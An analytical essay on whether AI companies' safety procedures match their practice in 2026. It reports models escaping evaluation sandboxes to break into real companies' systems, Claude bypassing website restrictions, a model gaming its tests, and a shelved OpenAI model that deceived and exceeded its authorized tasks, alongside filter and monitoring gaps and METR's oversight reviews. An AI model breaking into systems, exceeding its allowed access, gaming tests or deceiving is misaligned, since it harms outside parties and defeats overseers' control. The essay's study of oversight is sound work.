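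Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. They give it a practice target with a hidden piece of text to retrieve, usually in an environment without internet access. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs.

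Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the setup. In each case Claude broke into a real company's systems, and none of the companies had noticed. In the most serious case, it obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
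|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three cases that Anthropic later reports in July |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its search and stops all such tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies the three cases |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account of them |
| August | Anthropic finds the January case in records that its first search missed |
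| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January case |

The problem therefore went unnoticed for about six months, and the January case for about seven. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It watched some risky tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The three July cases involved six runs. A 1% sample of all runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem.

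The open connection looks like an error, since neither firm knew about it. Checking only a sample was a choice, but doing a weak check is different from skipping a promised one. These cases are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's staff ignored a written procedure.

They are better evidence that following a procedure may not be enough. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed that its models could behave this badly. The auditors had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that had no solution within its permitted scope. This suggests that a system card can describe every test accurately and still miss a serious danger, though one failure does not make the audits useless.

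Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It believed Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it thought Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

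The OpenAI case is harder to classify because the facts are in dispute. California's lawsuit, filed in November 2026, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's models escaped their environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, so the environment may have matched its description exactly and still failed. The case would be an example of policy-practice decoupling if California can show that staff skipped a precaution OpenAI's policies required.

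### Filters that did not run and monitoring that fell short

A longer gap involved the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

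Anthropic disclosed this itself in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether these eleven months count as decoupling depends on whether anyone knew. If engineers had come to accept the exemption because filters slowed the contractors down, they were following a different rule from the published one. If nobody had noticed, it was an error that lasted so long because the same setting removed the records that might have exposed it.

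In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other problems that the August 2026 risk report covers, including "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Agents are AI models that carry out tasks on their own. One instance does not establish a habit, but it shows that Anthropic's monitoring had not covered all its agents.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic considered the impact minimal but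 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

So far, it makes more sense to treat a model that works around a restriction as a hazard that the procedures should control than as an employee ignoring a procedure. Decoupling here depends on whether the people responsible watched the model as closely as the company's documents suggest.

METR has given the most direct answer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought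 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is good evidence that outsiders had too favourable a picture. It is weaker evidence about practice, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They compared documents and did not observe anyone at work. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

OpenAI has had similar problems to Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes gaps that outside testers found in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

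### Releases and work that the companies stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, according to a September report by Reuters. A company would almost never give up a release because of safety tests if the tests were only a ceremony. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month.

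Outsiders can learn more about whether a company's safety tests work from a cancelled release than from an uneventful one. Suppose a company with working tests cancels one release in 10, while a company with ceremonial tests cancels one in 100 for commercial reasons and says the reason was safety. A single cancellation is then 10 times as likely at the company with working tests. Ten releases in a row without a cancellation are only about 2.6 times as likely at the company with ceremonial tests (0.99¹⁰ / 0.9¹⁰), so such a run does little to show whether a company's tests work.

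The true ratio for OpenAI may be well below 10. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the company was under unusual scrutiny after July. The account of the tests comes mainly from OpenAI. Still, the tests evidently happened early enough, and mattered enough, to stop a planned release of a flagship model.

Anthropic has stopped work too. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its tests. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. All of this came before the July disclosures, so it was not a response to that publicity,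 though Anthropic described most of it publicly only at the end of August.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the company's costly choices outweigh its lapses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which he cites the delay of a model called Mythos and very strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The filters are also an awkward example because they may well have been very strict for paying customers during months when they did not run for contractors at all, and a list of costly decisions would not reveal that.

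Anthropic's disclosures also count in its favour. Meyer and Rowan expected ceremonial organizations to avoid inspection, but Anthropic searched its own records, told companies about break-ins they had missed, and published the results within a week. However, OpenAI's disclosure had made such a search almost unavoidable for a competitor, and disclosing a failure is different from preventing it. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for a letter to Congress, since walked back, in which it blamed the break-ins on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

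### What ethics staff describe

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Using decoupling theory, they conclude that policies had become disconnected from practices (policy-practice decoupling) and practices from outcomes (means-ends decoupling).

The workers described three obstacles. Their companies organized work around product launches, which made ethics hard to prioritize. Managers rewarded measurable results, and the results of ethics work are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn what other teams were doing. People who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, especially those from marginalized backgrounds.

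Ali and colleagues see these workers as trying to establish new practices, much like the equal-opportunity officers Lauren Edelman studied. But a team that managers reorganize every few months may not have enough time to do so.

Like the quality managers in earlier studies, these workers may underestimate how often their colleagues listen. The study also predates the frontier safety frameworks and concerns product ethics in general, not catastrophic risk. A safety team with the power to stop a release is in a stronger position than most of these workers were. The findings still suggest that daily work may depart from the documents when products launch, when goals aren't measured and when teams are reorganized.

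### How the known conditions apply

Users of a coding model can tell within minutes whether its code works, but not whether the model would help a malicious user build a weapon. Meyer and Rowan's theory therefore predicts that an AI company will follow its procedures for product quality more closely than those for rare disasters. No published study has compared the two inside one company, so this prediction is untested.

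Even the companies' own experts find safety results hard to judge. Anthropic describes its warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as a doubling of the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

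If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. A company that has to act when it crosses a threshold has an incentive to report that it hasn't crossed it, and with an estimate this uncertain, nobody could show that the report was false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

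Expert discretion also affects smaller decisions. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged a training environment as faulty, a human reviewer decided what to do. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. The reviewers were following the procedure, which left the final decision to them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

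Release pressure makes such dismissals more tempting. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Suppose monitors flag 100 environments a week and reviewers can properly examine 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting, and the quickest way to shorten the queue is to dismiss the warnings as false. An overloaded code reviewer at the software company would face the same temptation.

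Outside access has improved, which should narrow the gap between documents and practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, and that it would have no veto over their publishing a risk analysis.

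In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that publishing it could help competitors. That concern is legitimate, but readers still have to trust METR much as a buyer trusts a certification body.

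*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to those at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is serious, because auditors in Gujarat reported honestly only when the client no longer controlled their work. But METR has criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence against capture. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The October and November reviews, both published after Gyges wrote, were also critical.

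Sanctions are weaker than access. The fines under SB 53 are tiny compared with the companies' revenue, and regulators do not yet inspect these companies routinely. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises more often when regulators inspected them closely and less often when regulators threatened them. A lawsuit after an accident is closer to a threat than to regular inspection, although it can force a company to hand over records that an inspector would want.

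Staff commitment probably helps, and many people at AI companies care deeply about safety. Many of Anthropic's employees, and some of its leaders, signed a letter calling for coordination to slow AI development. But commitment in one part of a company may not reach another, as Waldman's privacy research suggests. The company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in April largely did not cover its evaluations, especially those that outside firms built, and the July cases all occurred in those evaluations.

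### Decoupling, error, immaturity or rapid change

Most of these conditions make wide gaps likely at AI companies, but the known gaps could have other causes. People make mistakes, most of the procedures are only a few years old, and the work changes faster than in almost any certified factory. The explanations differ in where gaps would appear and in what would happen once staff learned of one.

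| Explanation | Where gaps should appear | After staff learn of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Where closing the gap is expensive and outsiders cannot see it | It stays open, or soon returns |
| Error | Anywhere, without much pattern | It closes |
| Immature procedures | Mostly in new kinds of work | It closes, and similar work later has fewer |
| Rapid change | Where work grows faster than checking | It closes during a pause and reopens when growth resumes |

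By these criteria, the open internet connection was mainly an error. Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and resumed them only with new safeguards. Immaturity contributed, because the company had run such tests only since February 2025 and had few checks on its partners.

Rapid change is the better explanation for the problems with the training environments. In the example with 100 warnings a week, reviewers could clear the backlog of 200 in two and a half weeks if new environments stopped arriving, so a month's freeze would be more than enough. But if warnings then resumed at 100 a week, the backlog would return to 200 in ten weeks. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process during the freeze, which should help. If reviewers are still wrongly dismissing warnings as often a year from now, after the company has identified the problem and had time to hire, decoupling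 will be the better explanation.

Dates would provide another test. The August risk report covers models as of July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the report appeared on August 14, so the published report cannot have informed the decision to let them start. An internal review might have, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before internal use. An evaluator with access could list when each review ended, when executives made the decision and when staff first used the model. Reviews that regularly ended after the decision were ceremonial, however good they were, while reviews that ended before it and sometimes led to restrictions or delays were part of the decision.

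Executives can decide informally before a review ends, so the evaluator should also read the messages from the preceding weeks.

Evaluators can use logs to check whether safeguards cover what the documents say they cover, provided they start from a record kept independently of those safeguards. The filters' own log would have looked normal during the eleven months when the filters did not run for contractors, because it contained nothing from the contractors' platforms. An auditor who samples from the folder of review forms will likewise miss any case for which no form was filed. The evaluator should draw exchanges at random from an independent record of all traffic, such as billing data, and check whether the filters ran on each. If 2% of the traffic had bypassed the filters, a sample of 150 exchanges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

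An evaluator who found a gap in this way would still need to learn why it existed, including who knew about it, for how long, and whether anyone had asked for a fix and been refused. A gap that nobody knew about calls for better checks. But if engineers reported a gap in June and managers postponed the fix until after a September launch, the company was knowingly following a different rule from the one it had published.
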